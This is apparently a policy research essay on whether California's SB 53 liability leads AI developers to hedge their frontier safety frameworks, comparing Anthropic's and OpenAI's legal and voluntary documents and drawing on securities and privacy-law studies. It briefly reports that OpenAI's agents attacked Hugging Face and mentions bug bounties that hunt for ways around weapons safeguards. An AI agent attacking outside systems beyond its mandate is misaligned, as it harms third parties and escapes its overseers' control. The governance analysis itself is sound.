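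Anthropic responded by setting goals that are specific but not binding. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by January 1, 2027. The method had to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6. Missing the goal would have embarrassed the company but not forced it to stop releasing models. A careless developer could publish equally ambitious goals, so readers learn something about a developer only if they follow the results and trust the grading.

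On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is narrower than the company's old promise, which also covered training. But it shows that a developer may hold back without having promised to, so the loss of a specific commitment is weak evidence about what a company will do. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic loses.

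### The case that specific commitments pay

Amodei has long argued that careful companies can gain from their reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Once a few had done this, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is how the coordination game should work when one developer goes first, although Amodei has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, so the gains evidently don't always make up for the losses. And his recruits were responding to what the company did, which they might have learned about without a specific framework.

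Williams and colleagues likewise suggest that companies known for leading on safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and staff, but they do not estimate its size. In the model, the premium is at most 40, which covers the cost of specific wording when enforcement is accurate but not when it is error-prone.

A different argument is that detailed safety documents reduce legal exposure instead of increasing it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts ask whether a company's precautions were reasonable, not just whether they were common. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's lack of a working radio breached the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. A developer therefore could not defend weak precautions by showing that its rivals' were just as weak. The paper also cites research on the nuclear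 industry, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and financing easier to get.

This evidence comes from other industries and mostly concerns records of what a company has done, not promises about what it will do. A developer could get much of the benefit that Kierans and colleagues describe by keeping detailed records while promising very little.

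Developers may also benefit from strict rules that bind their rivals. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. OpenAI said its new safeguards had since caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

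Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He added that the protections might still be necessary. The requirements would not affect the smallest companies unless California also lowered the law's revenue threshold. Among the large developers, a common requirement would reduce the advantage of doing less than a rival. A careful developer would want this so that it could take precautions without falling behind, but so would a careless one that had already paid for the safeguards and wanted its rivals to pay too. OpenAI's request is therefore weak evidence of which kind of developer it is.

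## Whether published frameworks have become vaguer or more alike

If the pooling claim is right and liability has pushed developers into hedging, frameworks should have become vaguer once developers had to follow them. The differences between developers' frameworks should also have shrunk, and readers should now rely less on frameworks to judge which developers are careful.

Vaguer wording would not confirm the claim. In the signaling model, a heavier penalty can halve the share of commitments that careful developers make specific, yet readers can still recognize those developers by the specific commitments that remain. Similar wording would not confirm it either, because developers could all copy the same specific promises.

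### Twelve frameworks before the law took effect

The most detailed baseline comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

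Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the strongest commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. No company scored as high as 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them.

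Vagueness was therefore normal before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had already weakened some commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Any further weakening in 2026 might simply continue that trend.

A company loses points for leaving a topic out as well as for describing it loosely, so the scores don't measure vagueness alone. They also don't reflect whether the company follows its framework.

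In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updates. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven said how they would avoid underestimating a model during testing. Altogether, the frameworks contained 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent.

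Developers already covered mostly the same topics before the law, and differed mainly in how much they promised. Amazon said it would apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crossed a threshold. xAI published numerical thresholds but said it "may utilize" them. Counting topics would not reveal such differences or a shift toward vaguer wording.

### Grades from the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Five of the companies had published frameworks. The section on frameworks uses SaferAI's four categories, but the experts gave letter grades at their own discretion, so the results can't be compared numerically with SaferAI's.

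| Company | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The differences between developers had clearly not disappeared. The ranking by framework also matches the overall ranking, which is weak evidence that frameworks still revealed something about how careful developers are. It is weak because the experts knew which company had written each framework, and because the framework grade counts toward the overall grade. The experts also graded voluntary policies, which the law does not enforce. For Anthropic they had a legal document as well, but for OpenAI they had only the voluntary policy.

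The panel did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Yet the panel also found that frameworks had become fuller as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added material on manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Meta published a new framework in April 2026 that uses benchmark scores to decide when a model's hacking ability counts as high risk, but discloses no such scores for chemical and biological weapons. xAI was still using its August 2025 framework, which kept its numerical limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous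 winter, had already credited Meta and xAI with unusually definite thresholds, so neither company had retreated on every point.

The panel called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring messages did not match their conduct. That is a good reason to discount a company's words, but the pooling claim gives a different one: readers stop learning from frameworks because careful and careless developers write the same thing.

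### Anthropic's legal and voluntary texts

Since SB 53, two leading developers have begun publishing one document for the law and another for everything else. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets compare the March 2026 version of the compliance framework with the April 2026 version of the voluntary policy.

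| Subject | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disaster | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | The most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | The same types of weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not cyberattacks |
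| Thresholds | Two levels per danger, described in words | The same levels for weapons and sabotage, and a partly numerical one for automated research |
| Safeguards | A process for judging whether more are needed, drawing on monitoring and a bug bounty program | Keep or improve current protections against known weapons, and apply protections at least as strong to novel ones |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Depends on the scale, probability and consequences of harm | May also depend on rivals' safeguards, but the board and an independent trust must approve if that plays a major role |

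The legal text is vaguer than the voluntary policy about what Anthropic will do once a model crosses a threshold, which is where a specific promise would be easiest to enforce. The voluntary policy also leaves Anthropic plenty of discretion, but it gives more detail on who must approve a decision and which protections must stay. The legal text covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, and its thresholds for weapons match those in the voluntary policy.

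The gap was wider when Anthropic first published the compliance framework. Its voluntary policy at the time was, in Anthropic's words, a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic dropped that commitment, mainly because of competition and flaws it saw in the policy's design. This made the voluntary policy less demanding and brought it closer to the compliance framework.

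When Anthropic released the compliance framework, it said that document would meet its obligations under SB 53 and other regulations, while its voluntary policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This division is reasonable, because it lets a company try ambitious commitments without risking a violation if some turn out to be mistakes. But Anthropic also praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments later. Its own promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, which the law did not protect, though Anthropic abandoned the promise openly.

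The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, is much more critical. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says that the framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Gallagher concludes that nobody can enforce the detailed commitments, only the vague framework. Gallagher also argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find it compliant, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

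Gallagher may overstate how little the legal text requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the text maps capability thresholds to required safety arguments, and its tiers for weapons include required mitigations. Anthropic decides whether an argument is good enough, so how demanding those requirements are depends on Anthropic. The claim about motive is harder to assess, because a careful developer that feared losing a case after an honest mistake would want a document that is easy to comply with, just as a careless one would.

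### OpenAI's division, and developers without one

OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, designating its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer document that the European Code of Practice requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

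Three months earlier, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaching its Preparedness Framework. That accusation would be harder to make now that OpenAI has named another document as its legal framework. The timing suggests the accusation may have prompted the change, but Europe's enforcement powers were due to begin in August, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to publish a document that spring.

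OpenAI's two documents differ at roughly the same point as Anthropic's. Their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are almost identically worded. A model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats reaches the lower of the two levels in the Preparedness Framework and the middle of the three tiers in the legal text. The Preparedness Framework then links each level to types of safeguard, covering security, misuse and misbehavior by the model. OpenAI says there that a model at the highest level needs safeguards even during development.

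The legal text has tiers but doesn't assign safeguards to them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It treats whether a model has reached a tier as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The word "appropriate" appears more than a dozen times in twenty pages. Of the four versions of the cyber promise, the text is closest to a mixture of the general and discretionary ones.

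The contrast is one of degree, because the Preparedness Framework also depends on OpenAI's judgment that it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The legal text is also specific about paperwork, committing OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, reassess the framework at least once a year, and publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days. An outsider could check some of these promises, but they reveal little about how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

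The public version may also be vaguer than what regulators see. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its European framework, so EU officials may know of thresholds or safeguards that customers do not. In that case, pooling in the public text would leave customers and staff uninformed, but not every regulator.

OpenAI may not have separated the documents completely. It says that the two together describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. A prosecutor could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework.

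The other developers with frameworks do not clearly show the same division. The Future of Life Institute lists one framework each for Google DeepMind and xAI, and two for Meta that look like an old version and its successor. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to security levels from RAND, a research organization, but adopts only the general goals of each level, not RAND's concrete measures. xAI's numerical limits are more specific than most of what Anthropic or OpenAI put in their legal texts, but this evidently did not earn xAI a high grade. The panel considered the limits effectively non-binding because xAI names nobody with the authority to enforce them.

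### Hedging in one text while differing in the other

When developers write both a legal and a voluntary document, careful and careless ones can pool (look alike) in the first and separate (differ) in the second. Both types may hedge in the legal text, as they can in the signaling model when enforcement is error-prone. Readers could still learn who is careful from the voluntary text, but only if specific wording there burdens one type more than the other. If breaking a voluntary promise carried no penalty, careless developers would copy whatever careful ones wrote.

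SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk creates some of this difference, because it also covers statements outside the framework the law requires. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if a developer claimed in a voluntary policy to have protections that it knew it lacked. The ban exempts honest and reasonable statements, so it treats the two types of developer more differently than the duty to comply does, and it resembles the accurate enforcement in the model.

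SB 53's general ban on misleading statements restricts promises much less. A sincere promise does not become a false statement because the company later changes its mind, so the ban would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. SB 53 also bans false claims of compliance, but only for the framework that the law requires. Only the general ban could cover a false claim to be following a voluntary policy, as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. That seems a fair reading, though a developer could dispute it.

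The penalty is also small. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum for a single violation from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the ban by adding the good-faith exemption. Even $10 million is far below the roughly $158 million needed to deter copying in the model. California's Unfair Competition Law can lead to much larger total penalties and also covers voluntary texts, but it does not excuse honest mistakes.

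Readers may therefore have to get most of their information from documents that developers can change freely. Anthropic's voluntary policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision may show that a company takes its policy seriously, but a customer who relied on a clause in February could not assume it would still be there in the summer.

### Competition, immature tests and shared templates

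Liability is only one possible reason for vague or similar wording. The main alternatives should affect different parts of a framework.

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Liability | Vagueness where a breach would be easy to prove, mainly in the legal text |
| Competition | Weaker promises wherever keeping them could delay a release, in both texts |
| Immature tests | Vague thresholds for dangers that nobody can yet measure well |
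| Shared templates | Similar wording, whether vague or specific |

Competition best explains the retreat from promises to pause. Such promises are the most likely to make a developer lose its lead, and the retreat extended to voluntary documents. The panel noted that some companies had made their commitments depend on what rivals do. Gallagher also puts competition first, and cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. But competition does not readily explain why Anthropic's legal and voluntary texts differed in December 2025, since the company faced the same rivals when writing both.

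Immature testing explains some of the vague thresholds. In its legal text, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. But the scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that immature testing is only part of the problem. On analyzing and evaluating risk, where the science is least settled, the median company scored 17 percent, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 39 percent. On governance, the median was 20 percent, and combining the best practices would have raised the score to 75 percent. Naming an executive responsible for risk requires no new science, yet the median score for it was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

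Developers leave some details out of their published frameworks for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared it only with selected organizations. Publishing the list might have helped people trying to build such weapons. Even a careful developer with no fear of lawsuits would withhold some information like this.

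Shared sources account for much of the similarity between the legal texts. Anthropic and OpenAI both judge remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm, refer to "appropriate safety margins", and rely on "post-deployment threat intelligence monitoring". The European Code calls for signatories to set risk tiers and safety margins, so two companies following it would naturally write some of the same things. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR released for anyone to copy, draws mainly on the Code, and its description of cyber risk is very close to OpenAI's. Laws can also follow company practice. CSIS found that the state proposals that succeeded were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing.

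But a template doesn't have to make frameworks vague. The August 2025 version of METR's example set its cyber threshold at a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's cyber tiers describe what a model can do in some detail but contain no such figure. OpenAI may have feared being held to a number, or doubted that this one measured real danger.

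Liability is still a plausible explanation for why both companies' legal texts become less definite when they turn from thresholds to safeguards. Comparing two documents from one company rules out many other explanations, because the company's rivals, tests and general attitude to safety are the same for both. But compliance staff often write only what a law requires, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" its safeguards, so a company with no particular fear of being sued might have produced much the same text.

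### A before-and-after comparison that could isolate the law

Researchers cannot use an overall score to distinguish between these explanations, so they would need to compare individual clauses. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but a developer's total could rise because its framework covered more topics, even as its promises became harder to enforce.

Researchers could begin by removing company names and dates from every published version of every framework and dividing the text into commitments. Several trained coders would then independently judge, for each commitment, whether an outsider could tell if the developer had broken it. The versions should go back well before SB 53. Anthropic alone published four between September 2023 and May 2025, which gives some idea of how its wording was already changing. Because developers could anticipate the law, the "after" period should start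 by September 2025, when the governor signed it, and perhaps earlier.

Researchers can then compare developers that the law covers with those below its revenue or computing thresholds. Suppose the share of specific commitments fell from 40 to 28 percent among covered developers and from 40 to 35 percent among the others. The 5-point drop among the others would reflect influences that both groups share, such as doubts about testing, so the law's estimated effect would be the other 7 points of the 12-point drop among covered developers. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Small developers may face different competitive pressures, so researchers should check whether the share changed similarly in both groups before 2025.

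Where a company has both a legal and a voluntary document, researchers could also compare its commitments on the same danger in each. If liability matters, the two should differ most on promises whose breach an outsider could easily prove, such as a minimum number of testing days, and little on promises that carry little legal risk. If compliance staff are simply writing the minimum, the legal document should have little detail on anything the law does not require, even where a breach would be hard to prove.

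The result could depend on whether researchers count voluntary documents. If they counted only legal texts, they would think a promise had disappeared when the developer had only moved it to its voluntary policy. If they combined the two, they would miss that the Attorney General could no longer enforce that promise. They should report figures for the legal texts alone and for both kinds of document together.

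Measuring vagueness would still not show whether readers had lost information. To test this, researchers could give anonymized frameworks from before and after the law to people who buy AI systems or assess companies for investors, and ask them to rate how careful each developer is. If developers are pooling, the later ratings should be closer together and worse at predicting conduct that the readers cannot see, such as how long outside testers had with a model or how many serious incidents it later caused. Researchers would have to remove recognizable product names and phrases, because a reader who identified Anthropic or xAI would judge the company's reputation instead of its text.

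The main weakness of any such study is the small number of developers. Thousands of clauses from a dozen companies are not thousands of independent observations, because one general counsel may have edited every clause in a document. One company's policy change, such as Anthropic's in February 2026, could dominate the results.

New York's law offers a second test from January 1, 2027, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. If the frameworks published to comply with the law become more specific after that date while voluntary ones do not, the wording of the legal duty probably matters more than the fear of penalties, since New York's maximum fines are at least as high as California's. Most large developers will probably write one document to satisfy both states, so researchers who want a record of what California's law produced on its own should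 save the 2026 versions now.

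## What happened to corporate statements when liability changed in other fields

AI developers have had legally binding frameworks for less than a year, and only about a dozen companies publish one. US securities law offers a much better test of whether fear of lawsuits makes companies vague. Thousands of companies make statements about their future, and Congress, courts and state legislatures have repeatedly changed how easily investors can sue over those statements. Most of the changes that researchers have studied made lawsuits harder, the opposite of what SB 53 does. If fear of lawsuits makes companies vague, they should have become more specific after those changes.

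### The 1995 safe harbor

Suppose a company forecasts earnings of $1.10 to $1.20 per share and then earns 80 cents. Its share price falls, and investors may sue, claiming the forecast was fraudulent. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements", such as forecasts and plans. It protects a company from private lawsuits over such a statement if the company labeled it as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, if the statement was immaterial, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

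Companies could already reduce their legal risk by being vague, since courts often dismiss statements like "We expect another strong year" as puffery. The safe harbor gave them another way to reduce it, by publishing the figures with warnings attached. In the signaling model, this would lower the legal risk of specific wording without changing the risk of vague wording.

The safe harbor may also protect dishonest companies. The statute joins its conditions with "or", so a company might claim protection for a forecast it knew was false if its warnings were good enough. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) examines whether the law allows this. If it does, the safe harbor reduces the legal risk of specific statements for honest and dishonest companies alike.

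Early observers thought the safe harbor had changed little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reported in April 1997 that companies had not used it to disclose more. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, possible explanations were that courts had given little guidance on how the safe harbor worked and that companies still feared lawsuits under state law. Two and a half years after the act, Rosen argued that it had "wholly failed" to produce more forward-looking disclosure.

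The first detailed study, *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001), found otherwise among 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the act, significantly more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, and the forecasts were no less accurate than before.

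Companies also seem to have become more precise after the act, giving more detail such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. The change was clearest among computer and software companies. These findings come from an earlier version of the study, which covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996 (summarized in Stanford Business School, 1998).

A comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, such as the technology boom that was under way by 1996. The larger increase among high-risk companies makes the law a more likely cause, but those companies may also have had the most good news to announce.

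The act may have worked partly by making lawsuits more accurate. *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found that lawsuit outcomes were significantly related to its measures of a company's accounting only after the act. But unusual share sales by insiders predicted outcomes only before it. If honest companies became less likely to lose, the act moved enforcement from the model's error-prone case toward its accurate one, and the safe harbor was not the only cause of the extra forecasts.

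### When the risk of a lawsuit makes companies say more

Investors can sue a company for hiding bad news as well as for making false statements. A company that expects poor results can protect itself by warning investors early, so a law that makes lawsuits harder may also lead companies to warn less.

A 1999 court ruling let researchers test this. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, began requiring investors to show that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while courts elsewhere required only recklessness. Class actions then fell 50 percent more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, compared 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar ones elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling.

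The Ninth Circuit companies began to say less. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the two groups issued about the same number of earnings forecasts before the ruling, but three years later the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The Ninth Circuit companies also became about 6 percent less likely to issue any forecast in a given year. When a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform across the country, they became more likely to issue forecasts again. Houston and colleagues found a similar decline in Nevada after a 2001 state law reduced the risk of lawsuits there.

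*Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* (Dong and Zhang, 2019) also used two legal changes that affected the Ninth Circuit, one that raised the risk of lawsuits and one that lowered it. The quantity and quality of voluntary disclosure rose and fell with that risk, and the effect was stronger for companies with bad news.

State laws on derivative lawsuits, a different kind of lawsuit in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf, produced the opposite result. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board of directors to act before filing one, and boards usually refuse. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) cites an estimate that these laws cut derivative lawsuits by a third, and compares companies incorporated in states that passed them with companies incorporated elsewhere.

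After the laws passed, companies issued about 12 percent more earnings forecasts on the main measure. The section of the annual report where managers discuss results grew by about 7 percent. The forecasts also became more precise, and good and bad news increased by similar amounts. The increase was concentrated among companies that had faced a high risk of derivative lawsuits and those in industries with unpredictable sales or profits. Companies also filed about 8 percent more voluntary reports of important events, while the number of legally required reports did not change noticeably, which suggests that the laws mainly affected what managers chose to say.

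The results probably differ because each legal change made different conduct less risky. The safe harbor protected companies that made forecasts but gave no special protection to those that hid bad news. The Ninth Circuit ruling made it harder to sue over either, so companies had less reason to warn investors. Derivative lawsuits cover many kinds of misconduct by managers and are less closely tied to a sudden fall in the share price, so an early warning may offer less protection against them. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits their results better than a general rule that lawsuits either encourage or discourage disclosure.

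### Whether the wording became vaguer

Wang (2020), in *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, studied the wording of annual reports, which companies have to publish whatever their risk of being sued. The study compared 582 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 2,013 elsewhere, before and after the circuit's ruling. After the risk of lawsuits fell, the Ninth Circuit companies used about 2.1 percent fewer words and 2.4 percent more numbers than the others. Their reports also became easier to read, and their tone was closer to what their finances justified.

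This is the most relevant securities study for safety frameworks, because it suggests that companies facing more lawsuits replace numbers with words in a document they must publish. But the effects were small. The average report had more than 20,000 words, so a 2.1 percent cut removed a little over 400, and the cut was statistically significant only after Wang controlled for trends within each industry. Wang also counted every number, including dates. Other researchers found that companies in the Ninth Circuit manipulated their earnings more after the ruling, so some of the extra numbers may have been misleading. Even so, financial analysts' forecasts of the companies' earnings became more accurate.

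Wang found no change in the use of words that express uncertainty, such as "approximate". Companies may keep old hedges because they gain little by deleting them. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2007) found that companies added cautionary language when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove it when the risk fell. Studies of falling risk may therefore underestimate how much a new liability would increase hedging.

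Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2021) found in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, as Wang did, that the risk of lawsuits makes companies' financial disclosures harder to read, but Nelson and Pritchard found that companies at greater risk wrote more readable warnings. Both could be true, since the safe harbor requires warnings to be meaningful but gives companies no such reason to write the rest of the report clearly.

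Companies that have been sued tend to become less specific. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, studied companies in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies cut back on the kinds of disclosure for which investors could later hold them accountable, even though the safe harbor was in force. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that the companies disclosed less, and less precisely, but questioned the paper's conclusions. A company that has just been sued has often had a bad year too, so its managers may be less confident about the future for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit.

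Vague optimism can also lead to lawsuits. Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011), in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, used word lists to measure how optimistic companies sounded. Investors who sued targeted the more optimistic statements, and the companies they sued had made unusually optimistic earnings announcements. The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) reports the researchers' conclusion that managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk." But a company could tone down its announcements without giving investors any more information.

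Cazier, Merkley and Treu (2020) found that a positive tone was significantly less closely related to later lawsuits in forward-looking statements, which the safe harbor can protect, than in other statements. HKUST's *How Cautionary Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022) reports that when the SEC required companies to list their main risks, those that had not done so before began making more qualitative forward-looking statements, particularly positive ones. It attributes this to the legal protection that the warnings provided, and also reports that investors became better informed. With a safe harbor, companies may therefore write more optimistically as well as give more precise figures.

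However, more disclosure does not guarantee that readers learn more. *Does shareholder litigation affect the corporate information environment?* examined the same state laws as Bourveau and colleagues and found that share prices came to reflect less information about individual companies. It attributes this to changes in how companies invested, not to companies withholding or obscuring information.

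### Privacy policies

Privacy policies resemble safety frameworks more closely than securities forecasts do, because forecasts are predictions rather than promises. In a privacy policy, a company sets rules for its own conduct, and a regulator can punish it for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive since the late 1990s, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

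California has used the design of SB 53 before. Since 2004, its Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. But a company violates that law only if it acts knowingly and willfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53's duty to comply has no equivalent protection for a careful company that makes an honest or minor mistake.

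An early case shows how a company can respond to enforcement without becoming vaguer. The online toy store Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' personal information with third parties. When it failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued in July. At the end of August, Amazon revised its own policy to say that customer information would be among the assets transferred if it sold a business. Amazon was now promising less, but in clear terms. OpenAI made a similar choice when it said it would clarify the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, since the clearer promise will cover fewer situations.

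Privacy policies have become harder to use. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) covers more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites across two decades. In that time the policies doubled in length, and the typical one came to require another year of schooling to understand. They also consistently failed to mention common tracking technologies that other research had found on websites, so they were a poor guide to what companies did. Liability may have contributed to this, but so did new legal requirements and more complicated uses of data, and the study cannot separate these causes.

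Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, combined large fines with detailed rules about what a privacy policy must contain. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared 6,278 policies from before and after the change. On average, the later versions covered more topics and were more specific, although some became less specific as they covered more topics. Higher penalties therefore don't always make companies vaguer, at least when the law also requires particular details.

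Readers can tell companies apart when the format makes every company answer the same questions. In 2009, US federal agencies issued a standard privacy form that banks may use. Its table shows whether the bank shares each type of information and whether customers can limit the sharing. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) analyzed notices from 6,191 institutions and found large differences even between institutions of the same type. Some notices revealed that an institution was denying customers a choice that the law required.

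### Which findings apply to safety frameworks

The three kinds of document differ in how much a company risks by being specific, being vague or saying nothing.

| | Securities disclosures | Privacy policies | Safety frameworks under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces them | Investors and the SEC | Mainly regulators | California's Attorney General |
| When readers learn the truth | Often within months, when the company reports its results | After a leak, an investigation or a technical test | Often never, unless there is an accident |
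| How readers respond | The share price can move within minutes | Most people never read the policy | Some customers, staff and investors may react |
| Outside checks | Annual audits of the accounts | Rare, except under some FTC orders | None required by SB 53 itself |
| Honest failures | Usually protected, especially with good warnings | Protected in part by California's law | Still a breach, though the fine may be smaller |

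The finding that lawsuits encourage disclosure probably applies least to the safeguards that frameworks describe. Lawsuits have that effect when the truth comes out soon and investors lose money as a result, and neither may happen if a developer keeps quiet about weak testing. SB 53 also makes specific promises riskier to publish without making vague ones much riskier. The 1995 safe harbor did roughly the opposite, so the best guess from the securities evidence is that frameworks will become less precise.

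Bourveau and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Companies in unpredictable industries changed their disclosure the most, presumably because they found it hardest to predict which statements would later look misleading. AI developers face this problem as much as almost any company when they have to describe how they will test models they haven't built yet.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. In the securities studies, legal changes that cut lawsuits by a third or a half typically changed what companies published by 2 to 12 percent, although the gap in the number of forecasts after the Ninth Circuit ruling was larger. Effects of 2 to 12 percent would leave plenty of differences between frameworks. The effect on developers could be larger, because investors and analysts press companies for figures every quarter, which limits how vague they can become, and developers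 face much less of this pressure. It could also be smaller, because SB 53's maximum fine is tiny compared with many securities settlements, so developers may have less reason to hedge.

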